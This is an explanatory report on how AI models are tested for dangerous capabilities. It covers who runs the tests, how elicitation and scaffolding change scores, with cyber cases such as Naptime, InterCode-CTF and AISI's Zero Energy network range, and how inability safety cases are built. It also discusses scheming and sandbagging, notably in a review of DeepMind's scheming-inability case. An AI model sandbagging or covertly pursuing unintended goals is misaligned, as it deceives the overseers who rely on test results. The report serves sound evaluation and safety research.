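# Who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, how long they get, and what they gain by finding them

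## Why does it matter who tests a model and for how long?

Dangerous-capability testing checks whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause serious harm, such as assist in making a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or carry out long tasks without human direction. Developers and outside bodies usually do this testing before a model's general release, and developers cite the results when they explain why a release is safe. Often the result they cite is that testers tried to get the dangerous behaviour out of the model and could not. How strong that evidence is depends on who the testers were, how long they had, and whether they had any reason to succeed.

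*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a capability evaluation as a test of what an AI system can and cannot do, as distinct from a study of the system's effects once people are using it. Dangerous-capability tests are the capability evaluations that deal with harm. Testers usually rely on stand-ins because trying the harm itself, such as making a pathogen with a model's help, is rarely safe.

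AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the UK government's AI Security Institute of its first year of work, describes several kinds of stand-in. The cheapest are sets of questions, where software marks the model's answers against a rubric written by domain experts such as virologists or vulnerability researchers. In an agent task, the tester gives the model tools and a job, such as finding a piece of text on a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists push the model towards a harmful goal, usually trying each scenario only once. An uplift study compares people who work with the model against people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from the automated tests alone.

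Much of this work falls to a small number of groups:

- In-house teams are evaluators on the payroll of the company that built the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.
- METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures how long and complex a task a model can complete on its own. The British and American government institutes used its tasks when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker that funds evaluation research.
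- Apollo Research, which began in London, tests mainly for scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.
- SecureBio is a US non-profit that works on preventing pandemics and tests what models can contribute to dangerous biology.
- The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, and was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.
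- NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the American counterpart, inside the US standards agency. It leads unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers. Until autumn 2026 it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name in most documents about it.

### What elicitation adds

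A model's first answer is a poor guide to what it can do. The same model may fail when simply asked to do a task, but succeed when a tester splits the task into steps, lets the model run code and gives it fifty tries. Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, so that a low score reflects the model's ability and not a weak attempt by the tester.

To find out what a model can do, AISI's staff rewrite prompts and adjust settings such as temperature, which governs how predictable the model's output is. They fine-tune the model by training it further on material from the relevant field, and they look for ways around the safeguards that make it refuse requests. They also build scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it files, internet access or repeated attempts and processes its output. Elicitation engineers do most of this work. They are machine-learning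 specialists who may know little about viruses, and the virus experts may never have built a scaffold.

Under-elicitation happens when testers do not try hard enough, or in the right way, and so measure less than the model can do. It can produce a false negative, where testers find no dangerous capability in a model that has one. AISI, by its own account already one of the largest safety-evaluation teams in the world, wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come near what a "well-motivated actor" could get from a model. It has had two more years of practice since then, but in early 2025 Open Philanthropy was still inviting research on whether fine-tuning can reliably fix under-elicitation.

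Testers can also overestimate a model's abilities by refining their prompts on the same tasks they later use to score it, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for refining prompts and for scoring.

### How a failed test becomes a reason to release

An inability claim is a developer's claim that a model is safe to release because it lacks a given dangerous capability. The evidence is that the model failed when the developer tested it for that capability. Such claims are usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to operate in a given setting. The term "safety case" comes from older safety-critical industries.

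*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability from the claim that it has the capability but reliably refuses dangerous requests. Someone who finds a way past the refusals can use the capability, but if the model truly lacks it, that remains so even if the developer removes every restriction and publishes the model.

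*Safety Cases* (2024) spells out the steps that the short form of the argument leaves out. A red team, which plays the attacker, works out how someone could cause unacceptable harm with an unrestricted model. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that cannot do them also cannot carry out the harmful strategies. The model must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning must reliably bring out the ability the tasks call for. The model must also keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it. Lastly, the red team must be "sufficiently competitive with users", and with the AI system itself, at finding strategies that cause harm.

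When testers conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability, they have directly observed only that it failed their tests. They are predicting that it will remain incapable. They must also judge whether they thought of the right attacks, picked the right tasks, fine-tuned the model well, and were as skilled as the people who would try after them.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) found that developers relied mainly on inability arguments, which hold that a system is not capable of causing a catastrophe, and supported them mostly with capability tests. In theory, developers could also argue from an understanding of how the system works inside.

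*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of one such case. Google DeepMind had argued from test results that its model lacked basic situational awareness (a grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) and the stealth of a top human. The reviewers wrote a counter-case, arguing that the awareness tests covered a narrow range, that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested, and that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

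The reviewers' more basic objection would hold even if all these faults were fixed. Tests record behaviour on particular tasks, while an inability claim is that a model lacks a capability. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, they argued that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a high-stakes release of a model whose workings nobody can inspect. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was milder, judging existing techniques plausibly adequate for the systems of the time, though later safety cases might need evidence from inside the model. Models have become far more capable since then, which favours the reviewers. If they are right, better testers and longer tests can strengthen an inability claim but never prove it.

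### Finding and not finding

Who tests a model, and for how long, matters most when the test doesn't find a dangerous capability. Suppose a team asks a model to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a web server to take control of the machine. If the exploit works when the team runs it, they have shown that the model can write one. Further testing can't overturn that result, and it hardly matters who asked or how many attempts it took. If the exploit doesn't work, the team has learned only that the model didn't produce a working one with their prompts and tools in the days they had. Somebody else may get one from the same model next month.

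In December 2026, AISI reported tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberate way in, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

OpenAI can no longer argue that the two Astra models are unable to do this kind of task. Its case for their safety has to rest on safeguards, which AISI had switched off, or on limits on who gets access. Sol's score of zero is good evidence that it is less capable than the Astra models, since it faced the same network, but much weaker evidence that Sol could not do the task if someone else ran it. AISI pointed out that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results, and it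 did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

A positive result proves a capability only in the conditions of the test, and it takes further argument to show that the capability could cause harm in the world. The Zero Energy network, for example, had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Because of such limits, Open Philanthropy wants tests demanding enough that a strong score would be compelling evidence of serious risk.

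### The effort on the other side

The public needs to know whether anyone will get a model to misbehave, more than whether a particular team could. When testers fail to make it misbehave, their result is useful as a forecast that other people will fail too. That forecast is only as good as the match between the testers' effort and the effort of those who might later misuse the model.

People who use a model after release have some advantages over its testers. A popular model may have millions of users, and a few of them may know more about one area of chemistry or one type of software flaw than anyone on the test team. They also have no launch date to meet, and they can use tools that did not exist during the test. AISI notes that new agent frameworks and new elicitation methods from third parties can bring out abilities after release.

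Testers have advantages over misusers. Developers often give them a version of the model with the safeguards reduced or removed, while a member of the public has to get past the refusals first. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirmed this practice in May 2026, by which time the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Government testers can also draw on secret information about real attackers. Many would-be misusers, moreover, are not experts. When the worry is an inexperienced person, AISI thinks the test prompts should be the sort that person would write, and it reserves more specialised elicitation for when the worry is a motivated group with money. How much effort is enough therefore depends on which misuser the developer has in mind, and the EU Code of Practice, the European Union's voluntary code of July 2025 for general-purpose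 AI models, has a rule on matching testers' effort to the misuser's.

### Skill, time and incentive

Testers may have less skill, time or incentive than the people who eventually misuse a model, and any one of these gaps is enough to make a test miss a dangerous capability. Carro and colleagues also count the tools, settings and computing budget among the conditions of a test, and a model's refusals can lower its score no matter who tests it.

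A team can miss a capability because it lacks skill, even when it has time and motivation. Suppose a model can write a working exploit for a certain type of flaw, and a motivated team has a month to test it. The team's scaffold cuts off the output of each command after a hundred lines, so the model never gets the line that shows where its attempt crashed. An experienced elicitation engineer would notice the cutoff in the transcripts and change a setting, but the team doesn't have one. After forty failed runs, it reports that the model cannot write exploits.

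Testers who stop too early can miss a capability. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy. If AISI's staff had stopped every run after 24 hours, at least half would have failed, even with the same skill and tools. A team with time for only one 24-hour run would have had at best an even chance of seeing the capability.

A short test that misses a dangerous capability can also prevent the longer tests most likely to find it. AISI's early plan began with automated tests that took a few days, followed by one to two weeks of manual work and then several weeks of full expert red teaming. The heavier stages would start only if the lighter ones turned up something worrying. AISI listed as an open question how far the lighter tests can replace the heavier ones.

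Incentives can distort a test result without anyone lying or lacking skill. Suppose that on the last afternoon of a test, the transcripts show the model completing three of the four steps of an attack. A team that gains by finding dangerous capabilities raises the budget and runs the model overnight, and by morning the model has completed the fourth step. An equally skilled team at a company that plans to launch on Monday stops testing and truthfully reports that the model did not complete the attack.

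Outside evaluators have their own reason to be careful, because they need the developer's cooperation to test anything. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the large AI companies can limit the access of the independent firms that vet them, and can do without their evaluations. Even a government institute may be in this position. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill.

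## How much do the team's skills change what a model is found to do?

Outsiders can see a lack of skill more easily than a lack of time or motive, because two teams sometimes test the same model on the same tasks and publish different scores. The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity, where a computer can check whether an attack worked. In some, the second team scored many times higher than the first, often with well-known methods. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from skill, because the second team usually also gave the model more attempts or computing power, or used a newer model.

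### Naptime against CyberSecEval 2

Meta published a set of security tests for language models in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024). Two groups of these tests dealt with memory errors, which let a program write outside the space set aside for its data. In the buffer-overflow tests, the model had to write an input that made a small program print a score it could not otherwise reach. In the advanced memory corruption tests, the model had to make a program crash.

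Meta's researchers gave the model a program's whole source code and accepted only an input string as its answer. The model could not reason in writing, run the program or correct an answer that was almost right. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, scored 0.05 on buffer overflows, where 1.00 means passing every test. The researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state.

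Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for unknown software flaws at Google's Project Zero, tried the same tests with a scaffold they had named Naptime. It let the model browse the code, do exact arithmetic in Python, and watch in a debugger what the program did with each input. A further tool checked automatically whether the attack had worked. The model could reason at length and take up to 16 steps in each attempt. Glazunov and Brand also reran Meta's original prompt up to twenty times per test, which separates the effect of extra attempts from the effect of the tools. These are their buffer-overflow scores:

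| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The two stronger models scored far higher in one attempt with Naptime's tools than in twenty without them. Glazunov and Brand expected the scores from Meta's prompt to level off at around 0.50 however often they repeated it, because all its successes were partial ones that a model could get by varying the length of its answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime, which they explain by saying that a model needs a certain ability before it can combine several tool calls.

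The weaker models did poorly partly because they weren't told that the program contained a memory flaw to exploit. Meta's prompt left this out, and at first Glazunov and Brand's did too. When they added one sentence about it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

The results were less dramatic on the advanced memory corruption tests. Meta had reported a score of 0.16 for GPT-4 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand doubled that to 0.32 just by compiling the programs with AddressSanitizer, which makes them crash reliably on memory errors. Naptime raised the score only slightly in a single attempt, to 0.36, but over twenty attempts the score reached 0.76 with Naptime and 0.42 with Meta's prompt.

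When the team read the results, they noticed that many of the programs had a much easier way to crash, which the test's designers had not intended. After they removed it, the twenty-attempt scores fell to 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without. A skilled team can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. Later papers often quote a jump from 0.24 to 0.76 on these tests, but the two scores come from different models.

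Glazunov and Brand showed that Meta's scores were far too low, but they did not claim that the models were dangerous. They wrote that the tools still needed substantial progress before they could help security researchers in their daily work.

### InterCode-CTF

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (December 2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research reported a similar jump. Palisade studies what attackers can do with AI systems. The team used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag challenges from a practice site for high-school students. In each challenge, the player has to break into or decode something to find a hidden string, the flag.

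The set's creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of its 100 challenges. Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0 and suggested that such models had little ability to exploit software. Another group reached 72 of 100 with specialised interactive tools. Palisade's agent later solved 81 of 85, after the team dropped 15 challenges that were broken, needed vision or relied on unavailable websites.

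Those four scores come from different models and slightly different sets of challenges, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of Palisade's skill. For a fairer comparison, Palisade also ran GPT-4o in the original setup, where it solved 26 of the 85 challenges with one attempt each and 43 with ten. In Palisade's scaffold, GPT-4o solved 79 with five attempts. Palisade reached 81 by having o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model, write the plan.

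*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that this took five weeks. Most of the changes were mundane. The original setup showed the model only its last five commands and cut each result off at 500 characters. Palisade's staff showed it everything it had done, with up to 3,500 characters per result. They installed the programs that the model kept trying to use, made it put its commands in a valid format, and told it to think before acting and to plan partway through.

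They then undid the changes one at a time. Going back to the original way of reading the model's commands reduced the number of challenges solved by eight, the largest drop from any change to the scaffold. Removing the extra software reduced it by three, and so did cutting the time limit for a command to ten seconds.

Turtayev and colleagues worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, since an agent built on an older model sometimes submitted flags from unrelated challenges. They asked the agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, seven of them so quickly that the team thought they were easy to guess. They could not rule out that part of the set was in the training data. But GPT-4o would have memorized the same answers in the original setup, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 43 to 79.

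### GPT-5 in two sets of hands

A better-known disagreement followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. In the model's system card, which describes its tests, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version did about as well as the older o3 on capture-the-flag challenges and could not solve any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without help. OpenAI judged the model below its threshold for high cyber risk.

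Later that month, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) gave a very different impression of GPT-5's hacking ability. XBOW sells an automated service that breaks into customers' systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses. Running on GPT-5, XBOW's agent hacked nearly twice as many live targets in the same time as before. Its pass rate on XBOW's own benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and the median number of steps it needed to build an exploit fell from 24 to 17.

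These figures compare GPT-5 with the mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models that XBOW had previously used in the same platform. They do not compare XBOW's team with OpenAI's, which tested the model on different tasks, and de Moor and Ziegler made clear that they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment. XBOW sells the platform, so it has a commercial reason to argue that a good platform brings out abilities that a model does not show alone.

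XBOW's experience casts doubt on the impression that GPT-5 was little better at hacking than o3. De Moor and Ziegler had got little use out of o3 in their platform, but GPT-5 gave them the largest improvement they had seen. A difference between two models may appear only when the scaffold is good enough for the better one to use its advantage. Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5 with OpenAI, thought it was smarter than earlier models but not yet a dependable offensive tool. That is compatible with XBOW's result, because XBOW gave the model specialised tools, cooperating agents and a program that checked each exploit.

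The system card, as quoted by de Moor and Ziegler, described OpenAI's results as likely "lower bounds on model capability" because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. A lower bound can show that a model has reached a threshold, but to support its verdict that GPT-5 was below the threshold, OpenAI would need some estimate of how much a better team could raise the results.

### What domain experts contribute

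Project Zero and Palisade improved scores on existing tests. Someone first has to decide what to test, and in biology this is most of the difficulty, because no program can check whether laboratory advice is good.

SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention group, built its Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether a model can help when an experiment goes wrong. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio recruited virologists, partly by talking to dozens of them at a conference because the project was hard to explain in an email. The recruits had almost six years of research experience on average. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work, and other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed any question that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. It kept 322 questions,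 221 of them with an image, and left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

It takes a virologist to recognize a good question for the test. For example, a student might try to grow a harmless laboratory virus, find that nothing seems to happen in the dish, and send a model a photograph to ask what to change. A virologist knows this is a good question because beginners can lose months at this step, textbooks skip it, and something in the photograph rules out the obvious explanation.

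The virologist also knows how to judge the reply. If the model tells the student to change one ingredient and leave the dish alone for another day, a virologist sees that this gets the student unstuck, while a layperson sees only routine advice. The layperson might be more alarmed by a long answer about how a virus causes disease, which the student could have copied from a textbook. If the virus in the dish were dangerous, a grader who missed the useful advice would report that the model was safe.

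Virologists scored 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on their matched questions. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each on several tests and also found that o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists. Justen used only the text questions, but the agreement between the two studies suggests that an elicitation engineer can add less when a model answers a single question than when it works through a task with tools.

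Domain experts also have limits, which are becoming clearer as models improve. SecureBio found a few cases where models' answers consistently differed from the experts' answer key, and it did not assume that the experts were right. Donoughe, who was leaving his post as head of SecureBio's AI group, argued in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that experts can no longer supply the correct answers once models outperform them. The group is moving towards questions whose answers people can check even if they couldn't have produced them, such as predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Donoughe also wrote that scientists tend to overestimate both their own abilities and how much they agree with one another.

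### What elicitation engineers contribute

An elicitation engineer looking at the same virology test would instead worry that the test software might shrink the photograph until the important detail disappears, or cut off a long answer before the model reaches its conclusion. The model might also do better if it lists the possible explanations before choosing one. The engineer can find and fix these problems without knowing what the photograph shows, and a virologist might never think to look for them.

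How testers handle images can change what a test measures. *Beam Model Technical Report*, a developer's 2026 account of its own model, reports results only for the text questions, leaving out 172 of the 279 questions in the version it used. The developer disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the score as a result for the full test. The score doesn't show how well the model reads a photograph of a failed experiment, a skill SecureBio considers central to the work.

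Glazunov and Brand's cyber tests show both skills at work on one task. A sample program from the memory corruption tests reads the first four characters of its input as a number and the next four as the length of the text that follows. When tested with Meta's method, GPT-4 replied with four Bs and a long row of As. The program would read the first four As as a length of more than a billion and reject the input as too short, with an ordinary error message instead of a crash. In Naptime, the model could look up the relevant functions, build the exact bytes in Python, run the program and see where it stopped.

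Because they knew security, Glazunov and Brand understood that people do this job in a loop, forming a guess and checking it in a debugger, and that a model without that loop could not show its full ability. Their security knowledge also helped them spot the unintended easy crash. From working with models, they had learned that a model rarely explores several ideas well within one attempt, so several separate attempts work better.

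Testers need to be good at prompting models as well as knowing the subject. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), researchers watched people use AI assistants in a live capture-the-flag contest. Poor prompts and too little context often limited how many challenges the players solved more than the model's reasoning did. A test team made up only of such players could easily mistake their own poor prompting for a limit of the model.

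Much of the engineer's work is finding out why a run failed. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that software bugs can make a task impossible to solve. A pass rate alone cannot show whether more engineering would have helped. In 2025 AISI tried to turn this work into a procedure with *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and gives staff a checklist: run a pilot, compare against a proper baseline, fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools correctly, and try every prompting technique that might help. Staff report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the checklist as provisional, which suggests that much still depends on who does the work.

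### How much of the gap is skill?

The comparisons above mix skill with other factors, the biggest of which is computing budget. This is usually measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the most advanced models could complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to 14 hours with 50 million. A less skilled team with a large budget could therefore report a higher score than a more skilled team with a small one.

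The effects of skill and budget are also hard to separate, because a model needs suitable software, called a scaffold, to use a large budget. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and Irregular, AISI's staff had to add a tool that condensed the model's history so that long runs would fit in its memory. They could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

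The published cases probably exaggerate what a typical new team would add, because a team that works for five weeks and only matches an earlier score usually has nothing to publish, while a team that triples it has a paper. CyberSecEval 2 and InterCode-CTF were also easy benchmarks, and their original setups were unusually restrictive.

The fairest estimates come from the two cases where one team ran the same model through an old setup and a new one with better prompts and tools. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows rose fivefold, from 0.20 to 1.00, with twenty attempts in each setup. GPT-4o solved 79 InterCode-CTF challenges, up from 43, an increase of about 1.8 times, with fewer attempts in the new setup. Neither comparison held token use equal, and the new setups probably used more tokens per attempt.

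In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a better scaffold lets a model solve new tasks or only solve the same tasks more often. They ran each task up to 128 times with the original scaffold and again with an improved one. On a test that asks which criminal charges fit a case, the improved scaffold raised a small model's score by 25 percentage points when the model had one attempt, but by only 3 points when it had 64. With 64 attempts, the original scaffold solved 53 tasks at least once, and the improved one solved 49 of those and 7 others. On this test, someone with no special skill could have solved most of the tasks that the improved scaffold solved by running the original one repeatedly.

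Repeated attempts did not always help. One question in a research task asked who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold searched for the question a second time instead of following up the name it had just found, so the model never reached the right article in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for the name, reached the article 125 times and gave the right answer 122 times. A team using only the original scaffold could have reported that the model was unable to answer, however many times it ran the test.

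Kim and colleagues used small models and ordinary tasks, so the proportions may not carry over to dangerous tasks. But their results suggest that any team can check whether the score is still rising after many attempts. If it is, the team has missed abilities that more attempts would reveal. If it isn't, the model may lack the ability, or the scaffold may be hiding something the model needs, and only someone who understands the scaffold can tell which.

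A controlled comparison of teams would start with one model checkpoint and a set of tasks that none of the participants had seen. The organisers would randomly assign people to teams of domain experts, teams of elicitation engineers and mixed teams, with several teams of each kind so that one lucky team didn't skew the comparison. Every team would have the same number of days, token budget and practice tasks, but could choose its own prompts and tools. The organisers would then run each team's finished setup on the unseen tasks, with the same number of attempts. Differences between the kinds of team would show how much each skill affects the results, while differences among teams of the same kind would show how much the results depend on who runs the test.

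Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives different human teams the same model, tasks, time and budget. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) is a controlled comparison of scaffolds on a test of general AI assistants, but it does not study the people who choose and build them. Palisade's open hacking contest of March 2025 gave everyone the same tasks and 48 hours, but entrants did not have equal models or budgets. An entrant who had spent 17 hours on an agent solved as many challenges as a team that had spent about 500.

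### Too few people who know both

Some people in cybersecurity are good at both jobs, and Project Zero had such people on one team. They seem to be much rarer in biology. In 2025, after finishing its virology test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether they used language models in their own work. All of them said no, although almost all expected such tools to make them much more productive. Habits may have changed since.

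Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, described SecureBio as "one of the few organizations working at this intersection". SecureBio gets around the shortage by putting different specialists on the same team. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that its AI group tripled in 2025 and added people in virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. SecureBio still has to compete for these specialists. In the post announcing Donoughe's departure, Ben Mueller writes that its staff had passed up better-paid work at biotech and AI companies.

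Mueller also writes that every leading AI developer and every major government AI agency works with the group. That is a sign of its quality, but it means that tests by several organisations may rest on the same people's judgement of what to ask. If SecureBio has overlooked a route to harm, those organisations may overlook it too. These claims all come from SecureBio, which benefits if its skills are thought rare, and there seems to be no independent count of people with both skills. The EU Code of Practice may increase demand for them, since it lists qualifications for evaluation teams.

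### Can AI agents do the engineer's work?

AI agents can now do part of the engineer's job. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a coding agent that reads the code, scores and transcripts of earlier attempts, then rewrites the scaffold around a fixed model and tries again. Kim and colleagues used this method to make their improved scaffolds, so an AI system did the work in their experiments, including the search that found the producer of *Blow Out*.

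Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, tested how well different models do this work. The team, at the data company Scale AI, gave each of five leading models a simple scaffold, a fixed target model to run inside it and a limited budget for trial runs. The models could change any part of the scaffold's code apart from a few protected files. Each then picked its best version, and the researchers scored that on hidden tasks. They measured how much of the distance between the starting score and a perfect score each model had closed:

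| Model doing the engineering | Document questions (OfficeQA) | Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 48% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14% | 2% | 4% |

All five models used the same coding software for these figures. With its own company's software, GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on document questions, closing 49% of the distance. The choice of AI engineer mattered a great deal, as the choice of human team does. Ursekar and colleagues say they deliberately left their starting scaffolds untuned, so these gains show that a model can repair poor work, but not that it can improve on a good engineer's.

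AISI tells its staff to read the transcripts of failures in detail, but the models seldom did, and those that did gained no more than the others. Broader changes to the scaffold were associated with larger gains. However, *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), whose experiments used only Claude models, concluded that coding agents can run evaluations but lack evaluation-specific knowledge. In Kim and colleagues' work, the automatic improvements helped least on hard questions, where a dangerous-capability test needs them most. On the hard questions of one research task, the improved scaffolds raised the share that a small model solved within 128 attempts from 70.7% to at most 73.2%, while a larger model with the original scaffold solved 78%.

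None of these studies tested a dangerous capability, but cyber tests look like the easiest place to use such agents. An agent can try hundreds of changes overnight if a program reports after each one whether the exploit worked. In biology, people have to supply that feedback. An agent could tune a scaffold against the answers that SecureBio's virologists wrote, and it would learn to produce whatever they marked as correct, but it could not tell whether they had asked about the step that would stop a real attacker.

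## What can in-house teams, outside evaluators and governments each do?

Two equally skilled testers can reach different results if one has read the model's training records and the other can only send it prompts. Company staff, outside non-profits and government institutes differ in how much of a model they see and in what they may do with their findings. Since autumn 2026 there has also been a fourth arrangement, the embedded evaluator, who comes from an outside body but works inside the company for weeks or months with access closer to that of staff. This was the usual position of each at the end of 2026:

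| | In-house team | Outside evaluator | Embedded evaluator | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Any version, at any point in training | Mostly versions close to release, sometimes with the model's raw reasoning | Close to staff access at Anthropic, selected models and records at OpenAI | Versions before and after release, often with safeguards reduced |
| Knowledge of its training | First-hand | What the company chooses to share | Records and talks with staff, within agreed limits | What the company chooses to share |
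| Continuity between models | Follows every model | Lasts as long as the company agrees | Weeks or months, renewable if the company agrees | Standing agreements, but voluntary ones |
| Specialist knowledge | Elicitation, with hired domain experts | Usually one field, such as autonomy or biology | As for outside evaluators | Cyber and weapons, including secret information |
| Freedom to publish | The company decides | Anything from none to nearly full, by contract | Own report, after the company's redactions | Publishes some results and withholds sensitive ones |
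| Power over release | Advises the people who decide | None | None | None under the voluntary agreements |

### The case for in-house testing

A company's employees can start testing a model long before anyone else. They can try a checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, and ask the colleague who trained it why it behaves oddly. They can also reuse prompts and tools that worked on the last model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, makes this point in its report on third-party assessments and says that outside testing complements a company's own work but does not replace it.

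Companies also worry about leaks, since anyone who tests an unreleased model learns things that competitors would like to know. The Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and to show beforehand that they can protect it. METR sorts what it learns from companies into six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive material to a small part of its staff. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

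The objection to relying on in-house tests is that outsiders can't check them. OpenAI or Anthropic may report that a model failed every test for helping to make a weapon, but readers can't see whether the testers gave it good tools, or whether an earlier checkpoint got a higher, unreported score. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to show that material to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions.

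### What the companies ask of outsiders

The Forum names three functions for outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Suppose a company finds that its model falls just short of a threshold for helping someone make a biological weapon. To confirm the result, an outsider checks the company's test, perhaps by rerunning it. To see whether the result is robust, the outsider tests the model with its own methods instead. To supplement its own testing, the company brings in virologists to write better questions for its team.

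Outsiders can check a result in several ways, each with limits. Rerunning the test may expose a scoring bug or show that a small change to the prompt changes the result, but it requires a near-identical version of the model and full records of the first test, which the Forum admits are often hard to get. Reviewing only the test's design may reveal that a capture-the-flag contest measures puzzle-solving more than real hacking, but it will miss faults that appear only when the test runs.

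Other reviewers check whether the company's results support its decision to release the model. The Forum wants them to catch companies that conclude a model lacks a dangerous capability just because they found no evidence of it, which is an easy mistake to make. Because these reviewers work from documents, they are unlikely to discover new ways to misuse the model.

Robustness work can find what the company missed. If METR and a company's own staff use different methods and both find that a model can't complete long tasks alone, their agreement is better evidence than either result by itself. Testers may also attack the safeguards as a malicious user would, though the Forum warns that some of the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release.

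Bringing in outside experts improves a company's own tests but does not add an independent check on them. OpenAI wrote in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) that any one organisation would struggle to hire world-class experts in every relevant subject, so it had worked with outside biosecurity specialists to design its tests of GPT-4. OpenAI still ran the study and interpreted the results.

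In the Forum's account, the company decides which of these jobs to hand out, to whom and when. Critics want outsiders to be able to contradict the developer in public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which the developer states its safety claims, the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them, and the public can read the result. The Forum also wants reviewers independent enough to challenge a company's assumptions, but it mostly describes their purpose as building confidence in safety claims and says little about what a reviewer who disagrees may publish.

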